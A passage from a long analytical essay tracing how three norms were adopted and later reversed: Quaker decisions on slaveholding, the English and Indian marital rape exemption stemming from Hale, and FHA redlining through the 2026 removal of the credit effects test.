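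Economic interest explains less. *The Act of Manumission*, a student article by Sottile, argues that wealthy Quakers could give up slaves with little loss because they had secure status and could hire immigrants. It reports that the share of slaveholders in Philadelphia's upper class fell from 60% to 50% between 1730 and 1750, while among craftsmen and the middle class it rose from under 36% to over 70% in the two decades before the Seven Years' War. This may explain why the rich gave up slaves first and why the visitors later met resistance from craftsmen. But a fall of ten points is much smaller than the fall among Quaker leaders, even allowing for the different dates. And in 1758 the army was enlisting the white servants who might have replaced slaves, so the meeting restricted purchases just when slaves were most useful.

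In 1756 fighting on the Pennsylvania frontier made the pacifist Quakers give up control of the colonial government, and Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* describes how this led them to examine their own conduct. In its 1758 decision, the meeting reminded members that many of their neighbours were now captives while no Quaker was known to have been killed or taken, and asked them to show gratitude by freeing their own captives. The 1754 epistle had warned that slavery brings down "the displeasure of heaven", which must have sounded more plausible once the frontier was under attack. But the epistle came two years before the withdrawal from government, so the crisis probably sped up a change that was already under way. Most likely, new leaders made a decision possible and the war made it urgent. Individual owners then complied mainly because they were persuaded to.

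### What deciding by agreement did

The need for agreement gave slave owners something close to a veto. In 1729 Chester's quarterly meeting asked the yearly meeting to bar members from buying imported slaves, and the yearly meeting consulted its local branches. Several supported the change, but the monthly meeting at Chesterfield, New Jersey, opposed it, which kept its quarterly meeting, and therefore the yearly meeting, from agreeing. The yearly meeting issued only the mild caution of 1730, and members who bought slaves faced no real penalty for another 28 years.

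A majority vote might not have been quicker at first, because abolitionists would have lost it when 70% of the leaders owned slaves. Requiring broad agreement probably caused the most delay later, when owners had become a minority but could still block a decision. New England's Quakers, who also worked through monthly, quarterly and yearly meetings, made slaveholding grounds for expulsion five or six years before Philadelphia's did, so the procedure alone did not determine the pace.

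The reformers got past the veto in 1758 by compromising. Owners could keep the slaves they had, and only members who bought or sold slaves would be punished. But the punishment was exclusion from the meetings where Quakers made decisions, so the members most committed to slavery lost their power to block further reform. By 1776 the yearly meeting could forbid slaveholding "with great unanimity".

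The need for general agreement then protected the ban. Anyone who wanted to restore slaveholding would have needed the same agreement that abolitionists had spent decades seeking, in a body that had already expelled or lost its most stubborn owners. Eighteen years of home visits had also left fewer members with a reason to try. A bare majority in 1758 might have banned slaveholding sooner, but it might also have left a large, resentful minority with a chance to overturn the ban.

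Larger institutions could not easily copy this. The Quakers were a small religious society whose members cared about belonging, and visitors could call on nearly every owner in person. The society could also expel members who refused to free their slaves. Expulsion ended slaveholding within the society but freed no one, since an expelled member kept his slaves. A government that abolishes slavery has to deal with the owners who refuse, because they remain its citizens.

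## The rule that a husband could not rape his wife

Until 1991, a man in England who forced his wife to have sex was not usually guilty of rape. The rule goes back to one sentence by Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century Chief Justice, in *The History of the Pleas of the Crown*, a treatise on criminal law published in 1736, sixty years after his death. Hale wrote that a husband could not rape his lawful wife because "by their mutual matrimonial consent and contract the wife hath given up herself" to him, a consent "which she cannot retract".

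Hale argued that a wife's wishes about sex with her husband no longer mattered in law, because she had consented at the wedding for as long as the marriage lasted. By writing that she could not retract her consent, he conceded that she might want to. He allowed two limits. A woman forced into marriage had never consented, so the man could be guilty of raping her. A husband who helped another man to rape his wife was also guilty.

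Hale cited no case or earlier writer for the rule. The American legal scholar Hasday writes in *Contest and Consent* (2000) that this was probably not an oversight. Some scholars believe that English law already protected husbands before Hale, but even they trace the theory of permanent consent to him. The House of Lords, which ended the rule in *R v R* (1991), noted that no earlier English commentator had written anything similar. The best available date for the rule's adoption is therefore 1736, though that is when Hale's book was published, not when a court decided the matter.

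### How one sentence became settled law

Other textbook writers copied Hale. Edward East repeated in 1803 that a wife could not retract her "matrimonial consent". John Archbold's 1822 handbook cited Hale and gave his conclusion but not his reason. In Scotland, Baron Hume had published much the same statement in 1797, and the House of Lords thought he was probably consciously following Hale. American treatises reproduced Hale's sentence almost word for word. Hasday finds that more than a century after the sentence appeared, American lawyers had added no new theory to support it.

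For over 150 years no reported English case examined the rule, probably mainly because nobody would prosecute a man for something that every textbook called lawful. Hasday found no attempt in nineteenth-century America to try a husband for personally raping his wife. She found one from 1905, in Texas, where the appeal court threw out the conviction. Without prosecutions, no judge had to decide whether Hale was right, and each new textbook could rely on the ones before it. The textbooks therefore looked like independent authorities for the rule when they all relied on Hale.

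Hale's sentence also fit the rest of marriage law. Under a doctrine called coverture, a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's, so she had little or no right to own property, make contracts or sue. Couples could not change these terms by agreement, and divorce was hard to get. A lawyer who accepted all this had little reason to find permanent sexual consent strange. But the rule did not weaken when coverture did, though it should have if coverture was what made it plausible. American states began giving wives property rights in the 1840s, and none made marital rape a crime for more than a century afterwards.

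English judges first discussed Hale's sentence in R v Clarence (1888), a case about a husband who had infected his wife with a venereal disease. It was not a rape prosecution, but some of the judges objected to the principle, and their objections are the earliest in a reported English criminal case. In the eighteenth century, lawyers in the church courts, which decided whether unhappy couples could live apart, had already argued that a wife could sometimes refuse her husband, and had used words like "rape".

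### An objection that people heard and then forgot

Daniel Defoe argued in *Conjugal Lewdness* (1727) that a man could rape his wife and that he deserved to hang for it, but few people read the book. Organized opposition to the rule began in the United States soon after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 launched the country's first women's rights movement.

Hasday shows that the movement's leaders considered this issue more basic than the vote. In 1855 Elizabeth Cady Stanton published a letter calling "the sacred right of a woman to her own person" the starting point of the struggle. She argued that women did all the work of raising children and should therefore decide when to have them. Lucy Stone agreed but worried that saying so in public would frighten people away from the whole cause. When she married Henry Blackwell that year, the couple published a protest against the laws of marriage.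 Their first complaint was that the law gave a husband custody of his wife's person. Other feminists went further and argued that a wife with no way to earn a living could not freely consent even if the law allowed her to refuse.

Many people outside the movement accepted that forced sex harmed wives. Dozens of popular marriage manuals described the harm at length, and some warned that forced sex would ruin the husband's health too. But the manuals advised husbands to restrain themselves and did not call for wives to have a legal right to refuse. The law changed only slightly, in the grounds on which a wife could get a divorce.

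By the 1970s lawyers had forgotten all of this. One American judge wrote that no one had seriously challenged the rule before 1977. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, thought critics had only recently begun to attack it. Some of those critics also believed they were the first. Hasday blames historians in part, because they treated the campaign as a matter of birth control or sexual morality and the vote as the movement's main demand. She also thinks people prefer to imagine marriage as harmonious, so they readily assume that wives had always agreed to its terms.

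Another likely reason is that the campaign left almost no mark on legal records. Women could not usually become lawyers, the movement never specified whether it wanted criminal or civil penalties, and judges and treatise writers saw no need to reply. A later lawyer who searched the cases and treatises would have found Hale's rule many times but hardly any trace of the feminists' answer. The Quakers also lost track of the Germantown petition, but other Quakers kept making its arguments. The feminist campaign was forgotten for so long that defenders of the rule cited women's supposed silence as evidence that the rule did them no harm. Hasday doubts that remembering the campaign better would have been enough to end the rule. The campaign failed at a time when many people accepted that wives were suffering, which suggests that she is right.

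### The English exceptions

The first recorded prosecution of an English husband for raping his wife came in 1949. Over the next four decades, judges recognized more and more situations where a husband lost his immunity. The European Court of Human Rights' *C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) sets out most of them, and the headnote of ICLR's *R v Miller* reports the outcome of the one important setback.

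| Case | The wife's situation | Could the husband be guilty of rape? |
|---|---|---|
| R v Clarke (1949) | A court had ordered that she need no longer live with him | Yes |
| R v Miller (1954) | She had asked for a divorce, but the couple had no separation agreement | No, only of assault |
| R v O'Brien (1974) | She had a decree nisi, the provisional order before a final divorce | Yes |
| R v Steele (1976) | He had promised a court not to molest her | Yes |
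| R v Roberts (1986) | A two-month court order against molesting her had expired, and the couple had signed a separation deed | Yes |

These decisions contradicted Hale's reasoning that a wife could not retract her consent, because the courts now held that a court order, a promise or an agreement could end it. The result in Miller was especially odd. The husband had a right to intercourse but no right to use force to get it, so courts could punish him for the violence but not for the rape.

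The exceptions also helped the rule survive. A judge who could apply an exception did not have to ask whether the rule was right, and usually restated it. In Roberts, Lord Justice O'Connor ruled against the husband while insisting that a wife "cannot unilaterally withdraw" her consent. A year later, in R v Kowalski, another judge called the rule "clear, well-settled and ancient law". The exceptions covered wives who had already separated or gone to court, whose lack of consent was easiest to prove. A woman who still lived with her husband and said no had no protection, and more exceptions of this kind would never have given her any.

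The rule had to be abolished outright, unlike the ban on usury, whose exceptions grew until they covered almost every loan. Parliament repeatedly declined to abolish it. In 1976 a minister persuaded members of the House of Commons to withdraw an amendment that would have ended the rule and to wait for a report from the Criminal Law Revision Committee. In 1984 the committee recommended keeping the rule with one more exception. Parliament passed up another chance to abolish it in 1988.

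### R v R

The defendant in R v R had married in 1984. On 21 October 1989 his wife took their son to live with her parents and left a letter saying that she wanted a divorce. Three weeks later, while her parents were out, he forced his way into their house, tried to have sex with her against her will, and squeezed her neck with both hands. The trial judge, Mr Justice Owen, held that she had ended her consent by leaving and making her intentions clear. The husband then pleaded guilty to attempted rape and assault, and Owen sentenced him to three years in prison.

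Owen had only added another exception, but in March 1991 the Court of Appeal rejected the rule itself. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said that judges had been "paying lip-service" to Hale since 1949 while making more and more exceptions to his rule. He said that "a rapist remains a rapist", whatever his relationship with the victim. The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously agreed on 23 October.

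In the Lords' judgment, Lord Keith said that the common law, which judges make case by case, can change as society does. He said that marriage had become a partnership of equals, and that no reasonable person could still accept that a wife consents in advance to sex in all circumstances, even when she is ill. The main obstacle was a 1976 statute that defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, because some judges had taken "unlawful" to mean "outside marriage". Lord Keith held that the word added nothing, since sex without consent is unlawful anyway.

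This formally reversed the rule, 255 years after Hale's book appeared and 103 years after some of the judges in Clarence objected to the principle. It was only a partial recognition of error. Lord Lane called the rule "anachronistic and offensive", but Lord Keith said Hale had reflected the conditions of his time. Owen was more willing to criticize the past. He found it hard to believe that the common law had ever let a man beat his wife into submission, and said that if it had, this was "a very sad commentary" on the law and its judges.

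Public pressure and a Scottish ruling probably persuaded English judges to abandon the rule, which most lawyers had already rejected. New arguments do not explain the timing. In the 1970s Lord Lane himself had said that there was no doubt about the general rule. Stockton, a law graduate, gives most of the credit for the change to feminist campaigners in *Why did the case of R v R have to wait*, including the group Women Against Rape, founded in 1976. In 1989 a television programme publicized a survey in which 14% of married women said their husbands had raped them and 96% of women wanted the law changed. Scotland's High Court rejected the rule the same year, which gave English judges a recent example to follow. By September 1990 the Law Commission, the official body that advises on legal reform, could find hardly anyone who still defended the theory of permanent consent.

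It is harder to say when practice changed. The Times' *Marital rape ruled illegal by law lords* (1991) predicted a wave of prosecutions. According to Stockton, reports of rape rose from 2,417 in 1987 to 4,589 in 1993 while the conviction rate fell from 19% to 11%. These figures do not separate husbands from other men, so they are poor evidence of how often the police and courts acted on the new law.

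### Did the judges punish men for something that was legal?

The husband complained to the European Court of Human Rights that attempting to rape his wife had not been a crime when he did it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. He argued that the judges had reversed the law rather than clarified it, and that the Law Commission had expected the change to require an Act of Parliament.

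English judges had taken this worry seriously. In November 1990, two weeks after another judge had ruled that no marital exemption existed, Mr Justice Rougier held that the 1976 statute preserved the exemption. He said that he regretted the result but that a man should be able to know "where he stands" under the criminal law.

The European Court of Human Rights heard the case together with *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), which was harder because none of the established exceptions clearly applied to the husband. S.W. and his wife were still living in the same house on 18 September 1990, when she told him the marriage was over. He threw her out, and after she came back that evening he had sex with her. She said he had raped her at knife-point, and a jury convicted him.

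The Court ruled unanimously against both men on 22 November 1995. It held that judges may develop the criminal law gradually if the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. Courts had been dismantling the immunity for decades, so its end was foreseeable. The Court added that rape is so plainly debasing that convicting these men could not be the arbitrary punishment that Article 7 exists to prevent.

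The European Commission of Human Rights, which considered such complaints before the Court did, was less united. It rejected the first complaint by 14 votes to 3 and S.W.'s by 11 to 6. A dissenting opinion, available on the legal database Lexploria, calls Hale's principle offensive but argues that Parliament, not the courts, should have abolished it, because the courts' change applied retrospectively.

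The dissent has a point about S.W. A lawyer advising him in September 1990 could have told him that the courts might abandon the rule, but not that they had, since Rougier upheld it two months later. The Court's foreseeability argument is much stronger for the first man, whose wife had left him and whose conduct Owen had already brought within the exceptions. For S.W., the better argument is that Article 7 protects people who try to keep within the law, and threatening and injuring a wife were already crimes. That argument makes the conviction fair enough in a case involving a knife, but it would be less convincing for a husband who had used no violence that the law already punished. An Act of Parliament would have avoided the difficulty, but it would have left no remedy for women whose husbands had raped them before it came into force.

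### Partial repeal in the United States

The English courts ended the rule in a single case. In the United States, each state has its own criminal law, so reformers had to win the change in each of the fifty states. In 1976 Nebraska became the first state to abolish the exemption permanently, and in 1993 North Carolina became the last to give up its blanket exemption. These changes came 121 and 138 years after Stanton's public letter.

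Many legislatures kept part of the rule. Hasday reports that in 2000 a majority of states still treated rape in marriage more leniently, by covering fewer acts, setting lower penalties or imposing extra procedural requirements. Ohio did not repeal an exemption for husbands who had drugged their wives until 2024. That year, South Carolina still had a separate offence for spouses living together, which required aggravated force and a report to the police within thirty days. Marriage also commonly remains a defence to statutory rape, the crime of having sex with someone below a set age.

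By then, few people defended Hale's theory of permanent consent. The exemption's supporters argued instead that prosecution would invade the privacy of marriage and prevent couples from reconciling. The privacy argument is weak, because the state already prosecutes husbands for assault and those prosecutions are just as intrusive, but it gave legislators another reason to keep the rule. Most states also replaced "husband" and "wife" with neutral words such as "spouse". This made little practical difference, since nearly all the offenders are husbands, but it helped the exemptions survive in court, because American judges examine a law more strictly if it openly distinguishes between the sexes.

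### The copy in India

British officials also put the rule into the Indian Penal Code of 1860. Section 375 made an exception to the definition of rape for a man's intercourse with his wife if she was at least ten years old. The drafters may have taken the exception directly from Hale or from the English law that his sentence had shaped. India kept it after independence in 1947 and again when Parliament replaced the code in 2023. The Pioneer's *SC to begin final hearing on pleas concerning marital rape* (2026) quotes the current wording, under which sex between a man and his wife "is not rape" if she is eighteen or over. The new code took effect on 1 July 2024, nearly 33 years after the Lords abolished the rule in England.

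A copied rule can last this long because repealing the original has no legal effect on the copies. Each country needs its own campaign and decision, and the form of the copy determines who can make that decision. Scottish and English judges could discard a rule that rested on textbooks and earlier judgments, but India's exception is part of a statute. Copies also tend to omit the original reason. Hale gave an argument that later readers could test against changes in marriage, but the Indian exception contains only a conclusion. Its wording therefore does not become visibly outdated when wives gain equal rights, and its defenders can supply new justifications.

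Corrections can also spread, as Scotland's did to England, but only if the people in charge of a copy of the rule choose to adopt them. Petitioners in India have been trying to get the courts there to do so. On 11 May 2022 two judges of the Delhi High Court disagreed about India's marital rape exception, and the case went to the Supreme Court. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *SC To Hear Marital Rape Petitions For Final Hearing In December* (2026), the final hearing is due on 9 and 10 December 2026.

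The government opposes the petitions. According to Pandey's *Marital Rape Case*, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the court in September that Parliament and the executive must decide whether to make marital rape a crime. The government has also argued that criminalizing it could seriously damage marriage as an institution, and that other existing laws should deal with sexual abuse between spouses. One of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, replied that a woman whose husband forces her to have sex is "undoubtedly a victim", and that the only question was whether the state defines the act as rape.

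Roy reports in *Marriage doesn't mean extinction of individual autonomy* that the court intends to decide whether prosecutors can ever charge a husband with rape while the exception stands, and whether the exception is constitutional. Bagchi suggested that a prosecution would have to wait until a constitutional court had found the exception unreasonable or "manifestly arbitrary".

The argument that the matter belongs to Parliament is stronger in India than it was in England, because the Lords were mostly removing a rule that judges and textbook writers had made, whereas India's elected legislature approved the exception only three years ago. But Indian judges can strike down a statute that violates the constitution, which the Lords could not do. Doing so here would remove an exception to an existing crime, which is how Lord Lane described his own decision. The judges could also limit the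 ruling to future acts, so that no husband was punished for something the code had expressly permitted. Parliament could still legislate on penalties and procedure afterwards. Leaving the question to Parliament would probably mean a long wait, as it did in England after 1976.

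## Race as a credit risk in American mortgage lending

When the US government began insuring home loans in 1934, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) refused to insure mortgages in neighbourhoods where Black people lived or might soon live, on the ground that houses there would lose value. Hale's rule about wives openly stated a view of marriage that readers could dispute, but the FHA's rule about race looked more like a finding about house prices. Denying people credit because of where they live, even if they qualify personally, is called redlining.

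Congress created the FHA during the Depression, after private mortgage insurers had collapsed and housebuilding had fallen by 90%. The FHA insured loans made by banks, promising to cover a bank's losses if the borrower defaulted. In return, the bank had to offer a lower interest rate, a longer term and a smaller down payment than the borrower could probably have found elsewhere.

### Why the rule looked like sound finance

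The 1934 statute told the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans and left its staff to decide what that meant. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the staff concluded from the start that no loan was sound if Black people lived in the neighbourhood or might move there, because prices might fall over the 15 or 20 years of the mortgage. The 1938 edition of the FHA's *Underwriting Manual*, its guide to rating properties, warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". It recommended covenants, binding clauses in deeds, to prohibit the occupancy of properties "except by the race for which they are intended".

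*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the FHA's reasoning. The FHA expected another slump and worried that two things could reduce a house's value as security for the loan. The building might decay, so the FHA promoted better construction and inspections. The neighbourhood might change, so the FHA refused to insure mortgages wherever it thought the racial make-up could shift. Its principal housing economist, Homer Hoyt, wrote in 1939 that "even one nonwhite person" on a white block might start such a shift. Hoyt had brought these ideas from the University of Chicago and the property business, where they were conventional.

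The FHA's factual claim was partly true. Fishback and colleagues accept that prices tended to fall when a neighbourhood changed from white to Black, and they think the FHA probably made the effect worse. If buyers could not get insured loans in a mixed area, fewer could afford to buy there, which would push prices down. An appraiser who checked the FHA's forecast against later prices would then have found it confirmed, partly because of the FHA's own rule. This made the error hard to correct with evidence.

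Even an accurate forecast of falling property values did not require the FHA to exclude whole neighbourhoods. Savings and loan associations, local lenders whose leaders shared the FHA's prejudices about property values, kept lending to both Black and white borrowers and managed the risk by adjusting the down payment and the length of the loan. If a lender expects a $5,000 house to lose a fifth of its value, for example, a $3,000 loan is still well secured, because the house will be worth $4,000. Fishback and colleagues caution that a new national insurance scheme might not have managed the same flexibility.

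The FHA then spread the standard to private banks through its insurance. Before 1934, regulators limited banks' mortgage lending because a bank could not quickly turn mortgages into cash if depositors wanted their money. FHA-insured loans were uniform and guaranteed, which made them easier to sell, and new regulations encouraged banks to hold them. Banks made about half of the loans the FHA insured between 1935 and 1941.

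A bank that wanted insurance had to learn which neighbourhoods the FHA would accept. Developers often sought FHA approval before they built, which gave them a reason to put racial covenants in deeds. The FHA's standards also affected loans it did not insure. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote in the FHA's own magazine that an insured mortgage on one property gave local institutions "a yardstick" for judging others. By 1940 the FHA insured 13% of the mortgage debt on small residential buildings. In the 1950s, the FHA and the Veterans Administration together insured about half of all such mortgages.

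### Who drew the lines that mattered

Most popular accounts of redlining blame a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which was founded in 1933 and refinanced the mortgages of people who could not pay because of the Depression. In 1935 it began making maps of more than 200 cities, grading neighbourhoods from A to D and shading the D areas red. Nearly all Black neighbourhoods were graded D. The historian Kenneth Jackson drew attention to the maps in the 1980s, and many scholars then blamed them for decades of poor access to credit.

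To test this, Fishback and colleagues needed the locations of each agency's loans. The FHA had destroyed its location records, so they used county land records to collect data on more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The data covered the HOLC's lending from 1933 to 1936 and FHA-insured loans from 1935 to April 1940. They placed each loan on the HOLC's map of the city and looked up the borrowers in the census.

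| City | Homeowners in red areas, 1940 | HOLC loans in red areas | FHA-insured loans in red areas | FHA-insured loans traced to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 25 of 3,540 |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% | 0 of 556 |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 1 of 238 |

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) lent widely in the areas it later coloured red on its maps, while the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured hardly any mortgages there. The difference probably came from the agencies' instructions. As the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) explains, the HOLC refinanced existing loans, so it could help Black owners without disturbing segregation. The FHA had to design a new mortgage insurance system and promote new building, which developers had rarely intended for Black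 buyers.

The timing also suggests that the HOLC's maps did not determine where the FHA insured loans. The FHA began insuring loans in all three cities in the spring of 1935, and the HOLC finished its maps of them between May 1937 and October 1938. The FHA was already avoiding the areas later marked red, and where it insured loans changed little after the maps were finished. The FHA also had its own data, including a roughly 200-page study of Peoria, published in January 1935, with figures for each of the city's 1,167 blocks. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it started mapping, and it tried to keep the maps within the government.

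Three cities are a small sample, and Fishback and colleagues could match only 66% to 78% of the FHA's borrowers to the census, so they may have missed a few Black borrowers. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps this large. Their data are less informative about later decades. Other economists, among them Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, have used quirks in the HOLC's boundaries to estimate the maps' long-run effects on neighbourhoods. But in Chicago, where a comparable FHA map survives, the two agencies gave the same grade to 60% to 80% of the city. A study that finds lasting decline in areas the HOLC marked red may therefore be measuring the effect of the FHA's decisions. Neither agency created segregation. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) summarizes research showing that Black households in northern cities were concentrated in distressed areas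 years before the agencies drew their maps.

Eleven of the 25 FHA loans to Black borrowers in Baltimore were in Morgan Park, a prosperous suburb that a Black college developed for Black residents. Its covenants barred white occupants, and its builders deliberately did not connect its streets to the white neighbourhood next door. The FHA could evidently accept Black homeowners if they were well off and lived in a new, fully segregated suburb. Hardly any such suburbs existed, so this rule shut out almost all other Black borrowers.

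Two scholars cited by Fishback and colleagues say the FHA destroyed its redlining maps because of a 1969 lawsuit. The HOLC's maps survived in the National Archives, so later writers mostly blamed the HOLC. Fishback and colleagues did find one FHA map of Greensboro, with an unexplained red pencil line across it. Nearly all the FHA-insured loans in the city lie on one side of the line.

### Removing race from the rules

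The FHA had critics early on. The economist Robert Weaver attacked its policy in *The Negro Ghetto* (1948), and in 1966 he became the first head of the federal housing department, which had taken over the FHA. The government withdrew the norm in stages, each of which left work for a later one.

| Year | Change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–50 | The FHA removed explicit racial wording from its manual, then stopped insuring homes with newly recorded racial covenants | Builders and lenders could still turn Black buyers away |
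| 1962 | President Kennedy's executive order banned discrimination in housing with federal support, including FHA insurance | Homes and loans without federal backing |
| 1968 | The Fair Housing Act banned racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes | Lenders did not have to publish where they lent |
| 1974 | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act banned discrimination by sex or marital status in all lending | Congress added race only in 1976 |
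| 1975 | The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act made lenders publish where they made home loans | The data did not show who had applied and been refused |
| 1977 | The Community Reinvestment Act told regulators to assess whether banks served the areas where they operated | Regulators decided how strict to be |

The 1962 order best marks the formal reversal of the FHA's norm, 28 years after the agency adopted it. Dropping the wording from the manual in 1947 had not been enough, because staff who already knew which neighbourhoods to avoid could do so without it. Recognition took until January 2021, 87 years after the FHA began, when President Biden issued a memorandum acknowledging that the federal government had systematically carried out discriminatory housing policies.

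### What loan data could and could not prove

In 1970, a rejected mortgage applicant could not tell whether the bank was also rejecting the neighbours. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (which Federal Reserve History dates to 1974) required lenders to report their home loans by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Community groups could then compare a bank's lending in Black and white neighbourhoods with similar incomes, and they used the figures to argue that redlining had continued after 1968. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators had to consider a bank's record when it asked to merge or open a branch, so the groups could present this evidence to them.

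Regulators were reluctant to act at first. In 1975 community groups complained that Marine Midland bank was neglecting the places where it operated. The Federal Reserve Board dismissed the complaint and declined to use its powers over bank holding companies to "achieve favored social objectives". Two years later its chairman, Arthur Burns, told Congress that the Board already had the authority to consider whether banks were meeting local credit needs. In 1978 a consultant hired by the Board reported that its examiners showed "mild hostility" to civil rights compliance and that the Board itself hesitated to commit to enforcement. These findings suggest that the people responsible for applying the 1968 law were still not convinced of it. The Board then set up a specialized enforcement programme and a formal process for handling complaints.

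The loan data had a serious weakness as evidence, because a bank could reply that few people in a neighbourhood had applied, or that those who did were poor credit risks. In 1989 Congress addressed part of this problem by requiring lenders to report each application, its outcome, and the applicant's race, sex and income. The new figures showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white ones, but they did not include applicants' credit histories or debts.

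To fill that gap, Alicia Munnell, Geoffrey Tootell, Lynn Browne and James McEneaney of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders in the area for 38 further facts about applications made in 1990, including credit history, debts and down payment size. They sought the files of all of the roughly 1,200 Black and Hispanic applicants and a random sample of about 3,300 white applicants, and obtained about 3,000 usable files. They released their first results in 1992 and published a revised version, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, in 1996.

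In the revised version, Munnell and her colleagues reported that lenders had refused about 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. When they used a statistical model to compare applicants with similar finances and properties, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. Most applicants of every race had some flaw in their record, which gave loan officers room for judgement. The researchers suspected that loan officers gave white applicants the benefit of the doubt more often.

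The economists Theodore Day and Stan Liebowitz argued that data errors had produced the study's result, and pointed to files with implausible figures. Browne and Tootell replied in 1995 that the gap remained when they removed the disputed files. Other critics thought the model omitted facts loan officers had seen, such as whether the lender had managed to verify the applicant's information. Controlling for verification reduces the gap but does not remove it. Verification is also a questionable control, because an officer who wants to approve a loan may try harder to get the paperwork in order.

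Critics also objected that if lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers should have defaulted less often than white borrowers, yet default rates across Boston neighbourhoods showed no sign of this. The reply is that average default rates cannot settle the matter. A lender might accept white applicants with up to a 10% risk of default but Black applicants only up to 6%. If most of the white borrowers have a risk of 2% and most of the Black borrowers 5%, the Black borrowers could default more often on average, even though the lender treated them more harshly. A fair test would compare only the riskiest applicants the lender accepted from each group.

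These replies make it likely that race affected lending decisions in Boston in 1990, but they do not explain why. Some loan officers may have treated applicants differently because of race, or some lenders may have used standards that never mentioned race but screened out more Black applicants than the risk justified. Stephen Ross and John Yinger re-examined the data in *The Color of Credit* (2002) and concluded that the gap was real but that the study could not separate these explanations. Whether lenders who used such standards broke the law depends on whether the law covers outcomes or only intentions.

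### The effects test and its removal

For 49 years, federal credit rules considered both a lender's intent and the effects of its policies. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test came from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements shut out Black workers without measuring whether they could do the job.

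Under the test, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. Suppose a bank refuses all loans below $100,000, and this turns away far more Black applicants than white ones. The bank could defend the policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need. But the bank would still lose if another policy could meet that need equally well while excluding fewer Black applicants.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for most of the regulation since 2011, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. A lender that uses a neutral-looking criterion now breaks the regulation only if it designed or applied the criterion intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies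 for special programmes for underserved borrowers.

The FHA's 1938 manual would have violated a ban on intentional discrimination because it named race openly. Such a ban is less useful against policies that don't mention race. In 1938, an insurer that accepted only new houses in expensive suburbs would have turned away most of the same people, but an outsider would have had to prove that the insurer intended to discriminate. The effects test made the insurer justify the policy instead.

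The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute never authorized the test. The act forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as covering differences in treatment but not in results. Other civil rights laws do refer to results. The employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court called such wording of "central importance" in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects. It has never decided the question for the credit act. The CFPB also points out that in 1977 the Board relied only on congressional committee reports, which are not law.

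The CFPB added that lenders who fear liability for outcomes may consider race when they design policies, or avoid new policies that would widen access to credit. Its review of the test followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to abandon liability for effects as far as possible.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the rule opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it explained the effects test in Griggs, three years before Congress used it in the credit act. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee told courts to use Griggs as a guide. The act also makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this wording may refer only to degrees of intent. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation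 B*, the National Consumer Law Center finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the act for fifty years.

The hardest precedent for the CFPB to answer is the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. That part forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and contains no phrase about results, but the Court held that it also allows claims based on effects. The CFPB argues that this part is different because a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. This is a real difference, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the original section. The legal question is therefore close. Whether the test is useful is a separate question, and the CFPB did not claim that its reading of the statute settled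 it. It answered policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law".

Mortgage applicants keep more protection than other borrowers. They can still bring claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, because the 2015 ruling stands even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims. Borrowers who cannot prove intent must rely largely on state law for car loans, credit cards and most business loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Lenders must also still publish their mortgage data, but KPMG (2026) notes that the CFPB narrowed a separate rule on small-business loan data at about the same time. Small-business owners have therefore lost both the federal test and some of the data that could have shown a pattern.

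The effects test in credit was easier to withdraw than the one in housing because it rested on an agency regulation, which a later agency could and did rewrite without a vote in Congress. Opponents have sued to reverse the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that the first group to sue, in Washington, included the National Fair Housing Alliance and two companies, one of which does statistical analysis for lenders. They filed on 27 May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027.

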